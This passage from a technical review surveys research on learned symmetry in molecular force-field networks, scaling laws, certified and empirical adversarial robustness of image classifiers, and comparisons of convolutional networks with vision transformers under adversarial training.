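Here $\bar f$ is the average of all the predictions after turning them back, and the angle brackets stand for an average over rotations. If two orientations gave forces of $(2.1, 0, 0)$ and $(1.9, 0, 0)$ after turning back, $A$ would be 0.1. It is zero only for a perfectly equivariant network. (For energies, there is nothing to turn back.)

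Domina and colleagues studied PET, a transformer-based graph network without built-in rotation symmetry. The error due to imperfect symmetry was typically 10% of the total error for energies and 31% for forces. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, PET's force predictions hardly rotated with the molecule. Then the part that rotated correctly suddenly became dominant, and the symmetry grew more exact over the rest of training.

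*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026), which scores current models on equivariance, gives a very different impression. Networks with built-in rotation symmetry mostly score 1.000, while the PET models and other unconstrained ones score close to zero. This is probably because the test requires the symmetry to be exact to within rounding error, whereas Domina and colleagues compare violations with the model's other errors. The certification study also tested mirror symmetry, which many otherwise equivariant models have to learn from data. Some had learned it almost perfectly and others had not, and the amount of training data alone did not predict which.

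Image networks also learn symmetries imperfectly. According to *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), model size, data or training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than architecture does, but all types of model were less equivariant on new images than on training images.

Small symmetry violations usually do little harm in molecular simulations, but Bigi and colleagues give an example where they change the outcome. In calculations that ignore temperature, one cubic crystal form of titanium is unstable, but it is so symmetrical that the forces on its atoms cancel exactly. An equivariant network therefore leaves the crystal as it is. PET predicts slightly uneven stresses, which push the crystal into a different structure. Leaving the unstable structure can be useful, but it could mislead automated software that relies on the crystal's symmetry. Averaging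 predictions over rotations delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

### Does symmetry change how error scales?

Even if a network can learn a symmetry, building it in might save compute. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this on simulated solid objects that fall and collide. A network was given the objects at two moments and had to predict their positions at the next. The study compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, using training budgets from $10^{16}$ to $10^{19}$ operations.

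With few distinct examples, the equivariant transformer did much better, as the theorems on sample savings suggest. But the ordinary transformer became just as data-efficient when it trained for thousands of passes on randomly rotated and shifted copies of the examples. When there was enough data to use each example only once, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer's loss was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget. The compute exponents were statistically compatible (0.268 for the ordinary transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one), so building in symmetry seemed to change only the coefficient of the power law.

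With a scaling exponent of 0.268, the ordinary transformer would need about $2^{1/0.268}$, or 13, times as much compute to halve its loss and catch up with the equivariant transformer. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations, and two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant transformer used the hardware less efficiently, so much of its advantage could disappear in practice.

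*Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, 2025) reached a different conclusion. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four types of graph network on 34 million molecules, using each molecule once, and found very different scaling exponents. The last column gives the increase in compute each type would need to halve its loss, assuming the loss can approach zero, which fits their data.

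| Network | Rotation symmetry | Compute exponent | Compute increase to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain graph network | Not built in | 0.142 | 132-fold |
| EGNN | Built in, using vectors | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Built in, using distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | Built in, using more detailed directional features | 0.403 | 6-fold |

The ranking was similar when they measured GPU-hours instead of operations. They tried to teach the plain network the symmetry by adding five rotated copies of each molecule to the loss. Training then took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent didn't change. In another experiment, they repeated 1% of the data 100 times with random rotations. The exponent was again about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing.

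Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave symmetry for the model to learn, especially at large scale. But in their results, the amount of geometric information a layer could handle probably mattered most, and symmetry was only part of the explanation. EGNN obeys rotation symmetry exactly, yet its exponent is much closer to the plain network's than to eSEN's. The largest differences are between networks that all have the symmetry built in. Using more detailed directional features also improved eSEN's own exponent.

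### Unconstrained models that compete

Several unconstrained models are competitive at large scale, though they would be far behind if the plain network's exponent held for all of them. Bigi and colleagues trained a version of PET with 730 million parameters on large collections of materials. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for predicting which materials are stable, it scored 0.924 on the main measure, against 0.925 for eSEN. It also made smaller errors on crystal vibrations. The researchers had averaged its predictions over rotations, but this significantly affected only the predicted atomic positions.

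A smaller PET model did even better on SPICE, a dataset of drug-like and biological molecules. Its energy errors were lower than eSEN's on all seven parts, and its force errors were lower on five. PET trained for three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, and Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total training compute was about the same.

PET is still a graph network with built-in locality. Kreiman and colleagues removed the graph as well and gave atomic coordinates to a nearly standard language-model transformer. They trained it on 4 million molecular structures with random rotations and compared it with a published eSEN model that used a similar amount of compute, roughly $10^{20}$ operations.

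| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time per prediction for 100 atoms | 17.2 ms | 26.3 ms |

The transformer ran faster despite its size because current chips and software suit its operations. Kreiman and colleagues describe the two models as matching in accuracy, but the transformer's force error was 41% higher, and simulations depend mainly on forces. When the molecule rotated, the transformer's predicted forces rotated with it almost correctly, with an average cosine similarity above 0.99 (0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees). The transformer also learned something like a graph, in that attention in its early layers fell off steeply with distance and dropped at around 6 to 12 ångströms, about where designers of graph networks usually set the cutoff.

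*Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) describes a more direct way to teach a transformer the symmetry, using an extra training objective that encourages the model's internal features to become equivariant.

Energy conservation has been harder to learn from data. A network that calculates forces from the slope of its predicted energy conserves energy automatically. Predicting forces directly is two to three times faster, but Bigi and colleagues found that such models often did worse in practical calculations even when their test errors were just as low. They recommend direct prediction mainly as a fast first stage of training. Kreiman and colleagues also saw energy drift in simulations until they fine-tuned their transformer to derive forces from energy.

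### Why the studies disagree

Differences in how researchers count compute don't explain the conflict, since Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found much the same pattern when they measured compute in GPU-hours. Augmentation doesn't explain it either, because it didn't change the plain network's exponent even when the data were repeated.

The choice of unconstrained network is a better explanation. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used a simple graph network because ordinary transformers were unstable in their experiments. The graph network got worse as they added layers, so they enlarged it only by widening it. If their formulas held at $10^{20}$ operations, the graph network's loss would be more than 25 times eSEN's. Kreiman and colleagues used about that much compute, and their transformer's force error was only 1.4 times eSEN's. The two studies use different data and measures of error, but those differences are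 unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The comparison by Kreiman and colleagues has the opposite weakness. They used scaling laws to help choose the transformer's size but compared it with an existing eSEN model with only 6 million parameters. A larger eSEN, trained for fewer passes over the data on the same compute budget, might have done better. A fair test would tune both designs for each budget, and none of these studies fully does that for the strongest models of both kinds.

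The task may matter too, since colliding objects and quantum-mechanical forces are very different problems. But the disagreement between Brehmer and colleagues and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh is smaller than it looks. Brehmer and colleagues changed little except the symmetry. The closest equivalent among the molecular networks is the step from the plain network to EGNN, which raised the exponent by only 0.03. Brehmer and colleagues' exponents are too uncertain to reveal a change that small.

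## What theory says about size, shape and adversarial robustness

The comparisons so far used inputs that nobody had tampered with. Theorists have also tried to work out how much a network's size and shape limit its vulnerability to adversarial examples, and whether a suitable architecture can prevent them entirely.

### From margins to guarantees

Let $f(x)$ be the class that a network assigns to an input $x$, and suppose it is correct. An adversarial example within radius $\varepsilon$ is an input $x'$ for which

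$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

If there is no such $x'$, the network is robust at $x$ for that radius. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. A common radius for small photographs is 36/255. At this radius, an attacker could change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about two-thirds of a step each.

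Deciding exactly whether a ReLU network is robust at a point is an NP-complete problem, so it quickly becomes impractical for large networks. The Lipschitz constant offers a shortcut. It is the smallest $L$ for which the network's list of class scores $F$ satisfies $\|F(x) - F(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$ for every pair of inputs. Let the margin $M$ be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. An attacker can lower one score while raising the other, but the margin still shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$ per unit of distance. No change smaller than

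$$r = \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

can therefore alter the predicted class. If the scores are 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog" and $L$ is 1, then $r$ is 0.4/1.414, or 0.283, which is about 72/255. If $L$ is 10, the same scores guarantee a radius of only 0.028.

Neither a large margin $M$ nor a small constant $L$ means much on its own. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show an ordinary convolutional network with a margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image. The margin disappears within a distance of about 0.07, so $L$ must be at least about 100. On the same image, a network built to have a constant of at most 1 had a guaranteed radius of 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34. Von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Price of Robustness* that multiplying every score by the same positive number changes $L$ but none of the predictions. It also changes $M$ by the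 same factor, so $r$ stays the same.

Such a radius is called a certificate. It guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a link between the Lipschitz constant and the size of a network. Suppose a network with $p$ parameters trains on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, and the labels contain some random noise. If it fits the training labels so closely that it must have memorised part of the noise, then with high probability

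$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 × 3,072, or 153.6 million. The bound is about 10 for a network with 1.5 million parameters and about 1 for one with 150 million. Roughly $n$ parameters are enough to fit the data, but a smooth fit takes about $d$ times as many.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with random labels of $+1$ and $-1$:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant $L$ before seeing any data. In many high-dimensional distributions, such a function is close to its average value almost everywhere. It can't often equal $+1$ and also often equal $-1$, so one of those values has a probability below about $e^{-d/L^2}$.
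2. The chance that this function fits all $n$ random labels is therefore at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$.
3. A network with $p$ parameters of limited size can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions.
4. The chance that any of them fits is at most about $e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$. This is tiny unless $p$ is at least $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

Step 1 assumes isoperimetry, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere, but nobody has shown that it holds for photographs. The law also requires that the weights not be extremely large and that the labels be noisy, since without noise a small, smooth network might fit the data perfectly.

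The full formula also multiplies the square root by $\epsilon/\sigma$, where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level and $\epsilon$ is how far the training error falls below it, and divides by a logarithmic term and by constants. In one version of the proof, the constants alone make the bound about 100 times weaker. The theorem also assumes inputs scaled to a length of about 1, whereas most photographs have a much greater length in pixel values. The figures of 10 and 1 therefore show how the bound changes with size, but they don't predict the Lipschitz constant of any real network.

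The right value of $d$ is uncertain too, because photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 were 100, 5 million parameters would lower the bound to 1. Bubeck and Sellke's similar estimate for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, is 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments on MNIST, robust accuracy had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with these results highly speculative. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for data in general, a number of parameters proportional to $n$ may be enough.

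The law covers worst-case stability and training error, not accuracy on attacked test images. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the two for arbitrary data, but its general bound on $L$ grows only as $n^{1/d}$, which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it barely constrains $L$. Von Berg and colleagues extend the law to the average distance between an input and the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Under isoperimetry, a classifier that fits noisy data again needs about $nd$ parameters to keep this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as networks became wider.

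The law depends on a network's architecture only through its depth and number of parameters. A weight that a convolution reuses at 1,024 positions counts as one parameter, so the law is the same for a convolutional network and a fully connected one if they have the same depth and number of distinct weights.

### Why size is not enough

The law sets only a minimum for $L$, so a large network's $L$ can still be far above it. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits every training example by placing a small bump around each one. This function needs $n(d+1)$ parameters, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10. So a robust solution exists at that size, at least for idealised data, but training may not find it.

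*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that, on certain kinds of data, training a two-layer ReLU network of any width leads to a fragile solution. The trained network classifies new examples correctly, but a single small perturbation can flip its predictions for many inputs. Copying the label of the nearest training example is just as accurate on the same data, and an attacker needs a much larger change to defeat it.

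Starting weights can also leave a weakness that training never removes. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers data that vary in only some of the input directions. Training does not change the weights in the other directions, so they keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on squared weights lowers the paper's bound on how sensitive the network is in those directions.

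### Width, depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, tried to reconcile results that seemed to conflict. Bubeck and Sellke had found that robustness requires large networks, while two other groups had published bounds in 2021 that got worse as networks became wider or deeper. Zhu and colleagues measured how much a fully connected network's output changes, on average, under a small random change to its input. With $D$ layers, $m$ neurons per layer and $o$ outputs, their upper bound is proportional to

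$$\left(\sqrt{\frac{D^3 m}{d}}\; e^{-m/D^3} + \sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}\right)\gamma^{\,D-2}$$

where $\gamma$ depends on the spread of the starting weights.

As the width $m$ grows, the first term rises and then falls exponentially, and the bound levels off. Taken at face value, the formula for ten layers peaks at 500 neurons per layer. Adding width therefore worsens the bound in narrow networks and improves it in wide ones.

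The effect of depth depends on how the weights are initialised. With LeCun initialisation, $\gamma$ is 0.71, so going from two layers to ten shrinks the bound by a factor of about 16 if the network is wide. But the signal also fades from layer to layer. He initialisation doubles the variance of the weights to prevent this, which raises $\gamma$ to 1, and extra depth then makes the bound worse unless the network is very wide. Experiments with 2 to 10 layers and widths from 16 to 16,384 showed the same patterns.

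These bounds for deep networks assume that training barely moves the weights. They are also about random changes to the input, which are much weaker than deliberate ones. If the output is a linear function of 3,072 inputs, a random change typically has about 1/55 of the effect of the worst change of the same length.

A later result covers the worst case, but only for untrained networks. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) shows that with a variant of He initialisation and no biases, the Lipschitz constant of a wide network grows only as the square root of the logarithm of its depth. Going from 10 layers to 1,000 would raise it by a factor of about 1.7. This mostly refines the earlier findings, since the depth penalty of Zhu and colleagues also vanishes in very wide networks.

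For networks of depth $D$, Bubeck and Sellke's bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$, which seems to favour deep networks. But $D$ almost disappears from the bound if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is moderate. These results don't give a general rule for how deep a robust network should be.

### Networks with a constant of at most 1

When layers run one after another, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which makes any certificate based on it almost useless. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, however deep it is. One pass through the network then gives both a prediction and its certificate.

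Common activation functions such as ReLU already satisfy the limit. The constant of a linear layer is the most that its weight matrix $W$ can stretch any input. Designers usually aim for orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get them:

- *Penalise the difference between $W^\top W$ and the identity matrix.* This only brings $W$ close to orthogonal, so the limit isn't strict.
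- *Calculate $W$ from unrestricted numbers $\theta$*, for example as the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$, which is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, the result is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle.
- *Change the training step* so that each update moves from one orthogonal matrix to another.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson took the last approach in *LipNeXt* (2026). They also proved that a convolution on a single channel preserves distances exactly only if its filter has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image. Their network therefore has no learned filters, but shifts a quarter of its channels by one position (up, down, left or right) and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, so spatial structure still matters in a constrained design.

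Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because it multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks. Adversarial training may also weaken attention. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified vision transformer, the attention weights barely learn under moderately large perturbations and the network acts like a linear model.

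The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, the leading design of 2025. Both trained on extra computer-generated images, except LipNeXt on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy, radius 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 61.6% | 49.1% |
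| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Certified accuracy falls quickly as the radius grows. At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, it is 54.5% for BRONet and 55.8% for LipNeXt. Much of LipNeXt's lead seems to come from its size. Without extra images, a 64-million-parameter version had 71.2% certified accuracy at 36/255, barely ahead of BRONet's 70.6%. LipNeXt's main benefit may be that it can grow to billions of parameters with a reasonable amount of training compute.

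Hu and colleagues also varied size and shape separately, using 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 layers, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. With size fixed at 1 billion parameters, networks ranging from 8 to 128 layers all scored between 28.6% and 30.0%. Shape had a weak effect compared with size, as in the transformers of Kaplan and colleagues.

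The kind of layer can matter more than size or shape. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) reports that its 1-Lipschitz design did better on Tiny-ImageNet at every radius tested than an earlier one with 28 times as many parameters.

### What the guarantee costs

Critics usually object that the constraint lowers accuracy too much. LipNeXt classifies 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, while the best unconstrained NFNet reached 86.8% without extra data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier networks of this type often failed to fit even CIFAR-100.

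Defenders reply that the limit on $L$ does not itself rule out accurate classifiers. If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 classifies them all correctly with a radius of $r$. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) cites this ideal function as a reason for optimism, but also says that adding capacity to these networks is hard. Some layer types restrict the networks further. For example, a stack of norm-limited ReLU layers can't represent the absolute value function without flattening its slope. Using layers that sort their values instead of applying ReLU, or adding suitable residual connections, removes this problem, and theorists have proved that such networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

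Part of the lost accuracy comes from the radius designers choose. The same 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt design classified 57.0% of ImageNet images correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. Its certified accuracy at the larger radius was 22.4%. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes explicit control over this trade-off as an advantage, and reports that the constraint adds little to training time.

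More data also helps, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 measurements in which doubling the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. These replies make it plausible that the gap will shrink, but it is still about 30 points on ImageNet.

A guarantee doesn't strictly require a special architecture. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and takes a majority vote, and it works with any classifier. If the noise has standard deviation $s$ and the two leading classes get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the certified radius is

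$$\frac{s}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $s = 0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. But the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the shares are estimates, and each image takes thousands or tens of thousands of passes through the network. Adversarial training also works with any architecture, but it produces only a score against the attacks that someone has tried. The special advantage of a 1-Lipschitz architecture is a deterministic guarantee from a single pass.

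Even that guarantee applies to exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs that broke the certificates of a formally verified program because of rounding in the network. An adversary who controlled the weights could make the program issue false certificates for ordinary test images. To fix this, Murray separately calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere within the radius and allows for that in the certificate.

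## Measured robustness of different architectures

Most networks have no certificate of robustness, so researchers attack them and measure the share of test images they still classify correctly. This robust accuracy is usually close to zero after ordinary training. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) attacked a convolutional network and a vision transformer that each classified about 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When the attack could change each colour value by up to about a quarter of a step on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy fell to 17.8% for the convolutional network and 22.1% for the transformer. With changes of up to four steps, both scored 0%.

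These attacks limit the change to each colour value separately, not the total length of the change. Common limits are 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.74, roughly 12 times the common certificate radius of 36/255. Robust accuracy and certified accuracy are therefore not directly comparable.

### Adversarial training

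The standard defence is adversarial training, which looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each training image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single colour value. Researchers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). The program calculates how the loss depends on each colour value, moves each value one small step in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value that has passed the limit to the limit. For instance, with a limit of 4 and a step of 2, a value of 100 can move to 102 and then 104, but a third step in the same direction leaves it at 104. After a few steps, the network trains on the altered image.

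Every attack step requires another pass through the network, so training with ten steps takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training. TRADES, a popular variant, trains on the unaltered image and adds a penalty when the network's predictions for the altered and unaltered versions differ.

### Why weak attacks made fragile networks look safe

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may succeed where the one tested failed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated scores to two weaknesses in the PGD attack. It uses a fixed step size, which may suit a particular network poorly, and it usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which can vanish.

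Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 5 and the only other class a score of 3. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 88% and 12%. If the network multiplied both scores by 100, it would still predict the same classes, but the wrong class's probability would be about $10^{-87}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to move in, so the attack fails even though the network is no more robust than before.

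Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack:

- A version of PGD that reduces its own step size when progress stalls.
- The same method with a different loss, which divides the gap between the two leading scores by the gap between the first and third. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction.
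- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, so a vanishing gradient can't stop it.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. One CIFAR-10 network scored 89.5% against the first attack and 35.8% against Square Attack, but 0% against the other two, so its robust accuracy was 0%. Its creators had reported 31.4%. Croce and Hein tested 49 published networks without random components and got a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for all but one. For 13, the drop was more than 10 percentage points.

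AutoAttack is recommended as a minimum test, because an attack designed for a particular defence may be more effective. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) says that AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark and that researchers often measure robustness improperly.

### Are transformers harder to attack?

Several early studies concluded that vision transformers resist attacks better than convolutional networks. Bai and colleagues pointed out that these studies often compared a transformer with 86 million parameters to a convolutional network with 25 million. The training data, number of epochs (passes through the data) and augmentation could also differ. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 25 million parameters, to DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million. They trained both for 100 epochs on ImageNet, with one-step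 attacks of up to 4/255.

| Network | Activation function | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.8% | 26.4% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.5% | 35.5% |

The transformer's nine-point lead disappeared when ResNet-50 used the transformer's activation function, GELU, instead of ReLU. This is good evidence that attention isn't needed for robustness. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, which makes the gradients in adversarial training less useful, while GELU is smooth. The experiment also shows that a small architectural choice can matter a lot, because an activation function is part of the architecture. Bai and colleagues instead describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe.

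Each network kept its own optimiser and augmentation in this comparison because swapping them made the results worse. The transformer's accuracy against 100-step PGD fell from 40.3% to 31.9% when it was trained with ResNet's training recipe, and adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed when it used the transformer's optimiser.

Data augmentation explained another apparent advantage of transformers. In an attack that pastes up to four textured patches over as much as 10% of the image, DeiT-S scored 47.7% and ResNet-50 scored 19.7% with their usual training. DeiT-S's usual training included images with pasted-in pieces of other images, and ResNet-50 reached 52.4% after similar augmentation.

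Later rankings have continued to favour transformers. In *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit and benchmark from Alibaba, transformers took the top five places under AutoAttack on ImageNet. The best was a Swin Transformer at 47.4%, while the best convolutional network scored 41.7%. However, under the toolkit's basic recipes, transformers were trained for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, and convolutional networks for 90 epochs with simple crops and flips. The ranking therefore has much the same problem as the early studies.

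### Architecture against training recipe

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, separated the two effects by training several designs with the same recipes. ConvNeXt-T is convolutional and lowers the image's resolution in stages. ViT-S is a transformer that keeps the same resolution throughout. Isotropic ConvNeXt-S has the transformer's layout but uses convolution instead of attention. Each design normally begins by cutting the image into patches. They also tried replacing this step with a convolutional stem, a few small convolutions that add almost no parameters.

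The basic recipe was 50 epochs of training from random weights with simple crops. The improved recipe started from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet images, used strong augmentation and ran for 300 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy at 4/255.

| Design | Basic recipe | Improved recipe | Gain from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 37.1% | 48.6% | 11.5 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 37.6% | 49.5% | 11.9 |
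| ViT-S | 31.8% | 44.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-S, convolutional stem | 34.4% | 48.1% | 13.7 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | 31.7% | 44.2% | 12.5 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S, convolutional stem | 33.5% | 45.9% | 12.4 |

The better recipe raised every design's score by 11.5 to 13.7 points, about twice the gap between the best and worst designs under either recipe. A researcher who used the better recipe on only one of the six designs could make that design look best, whichever one it was.

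Judging by the table, the choice between attention and convolution seems to matter less than the layout around it. ViT-S and isotropic ConvNeXt-S have the same layout, and without the convolutional stem their scores were within 0.2 points of each other. With the stem, ViT-S scored 0.9 points higher under the basic recipe and 2.2 points higher under the improved one. ConvNeXt-T, which lowers the resolution in stages, scored 3.6 to 5.4 points higher than the isotropic version, though it also has about a quarter more parameters.

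Starting from an ordinarily trained network helped the transformer more than ConvNeXt-T (7.3 points against 4.5 without the stem). Zhang and colleagues found that attention barely learns under moderate perturbations, so the transformer may have benefited from starting with useful attention weights already learned on clean images. But isotropic ConvNeXt-S, which has no attention, gained 7.2 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

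The ranking also changes with the type of attack. All these networks were trained only against attacks that limit the change to each colour value. When Singh and colleagues instead limited the total length of the change to 2, the convolutional stem raised ConvNeXt-T's score from 38.0% to 48.4% under the improved recipe, although it had added less than one point against the type of attack used in training. They do not know why. Among their larger networks, the best ConvNeXt beat the best transformer against the type of attack used in training (56.3% to 54.7%), but the transformer won when the total length was limited (56.3% to 49.4%).

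### Size, depth and building blocks

Larger networks are usually more robust after adversarial training. With the stem and 50 epochs of training, ConvNeXt's robust accuracy rose from 47.5% at 29 million parameters to 54.4% at 89 million. This 6.9-point gain is slightly larger than the gap between the best and worst small designs, but only about half the gain from the better recipe.

The same architecture can get very different robustness scores from different research groups. Singh and colleagues list adversarially trained versions of ViT-B, a transformer with 87 million parameters, that score 43.0%, 50.0% and 53.5%. On CIFAR-10, the amount of data also seems to matter. The most robust network that Croce and Hein tested scored 59.5% and had trained on extra images. The best network without extra images or pretraining scored 53.4%, though the two also differed in training method. For ImageNet,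 Singh and colleagues got no further benefit from starting with a network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

Depth and width both improve robustness, but depth may help more. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, increasing the number of layers from 50 to 101 raised a ResNet's robust accuracy from 34.9% to 41.0%. A wider 50-layer ResNet from another library scored 38.1%, although it has 69 million parameters and the 101-layer network has 45 million. The two libraries' standard ResNet-50s scored almost the same, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

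Robustness also depends on where the extra capacity goes. *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) describes earlier work in which making the last stage of a wide ResNet narrower and shallower could improve its robustness, so a bigger network is not always more robust.

Some components improve ordinary accuracy but reduce robustness. Squeeze-and-excitation modules rescale each channel according to the content of the whole image. In experiments by Mao and colleagues, adding these modules to ResNets with 50 and 101 layers raised the ordinary accuracy of both by about 1.6 points but lowered their robust accuracy by 1.3 and 3.9 points respectively. Batch normalisation can also reduce robustness, because it uses the same statistics for clean and attacked images, which have different distributions.

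### Fine-tuning pretrained networks

Many users have only a few thousand images and start from someone else's pretrained network. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tested 40 such networks, covering 19 architectures. The researchers fine-tuned each one on six small datasets using two losses (ordinary adversarial training and TRADES) and three protocols, which makes 1,440 configurations. They tuned the settings for each configuration separately, which many earlier benchmarks had not done. They measured each configuration's accuracy on unaltered images, under three kinds of AutoAttack, and under common corruptions such as blur and snow, for 7,200 measurements in all.

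The best configuration combined TRADES with a ConvNeXt that had supervised pretraining on ImageNet-22k (the full ImageNet collection), and it averaged 66% over all datasets and test conditions. The next two were versions of CoAtNet, a hybrid of convolution and attention, and averaged between 62% and 63%. A convolutional network came first on each of the six datasets. Among networks with 5 to 10 million parameters, a hybrid did best, at about 53%.

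These results count against the idea that transformers are naturally more robust, but they are better evidence for ConvNeXt than for convolution in general. ConvNeXt-base was the only convolutional architecture in the largest size group, where it was compared with three attention-based ones. The choice of loss also affected the comparison, because TRADES helped convolutional and hybrid networks but made little difference to attention-based ones. The researchers gave each network the same computing budget for tuning, so networks that were slow to train got fewer trials. They tested no networks above 90 million parameters and acknowledge that attention may do better at larger sizes.

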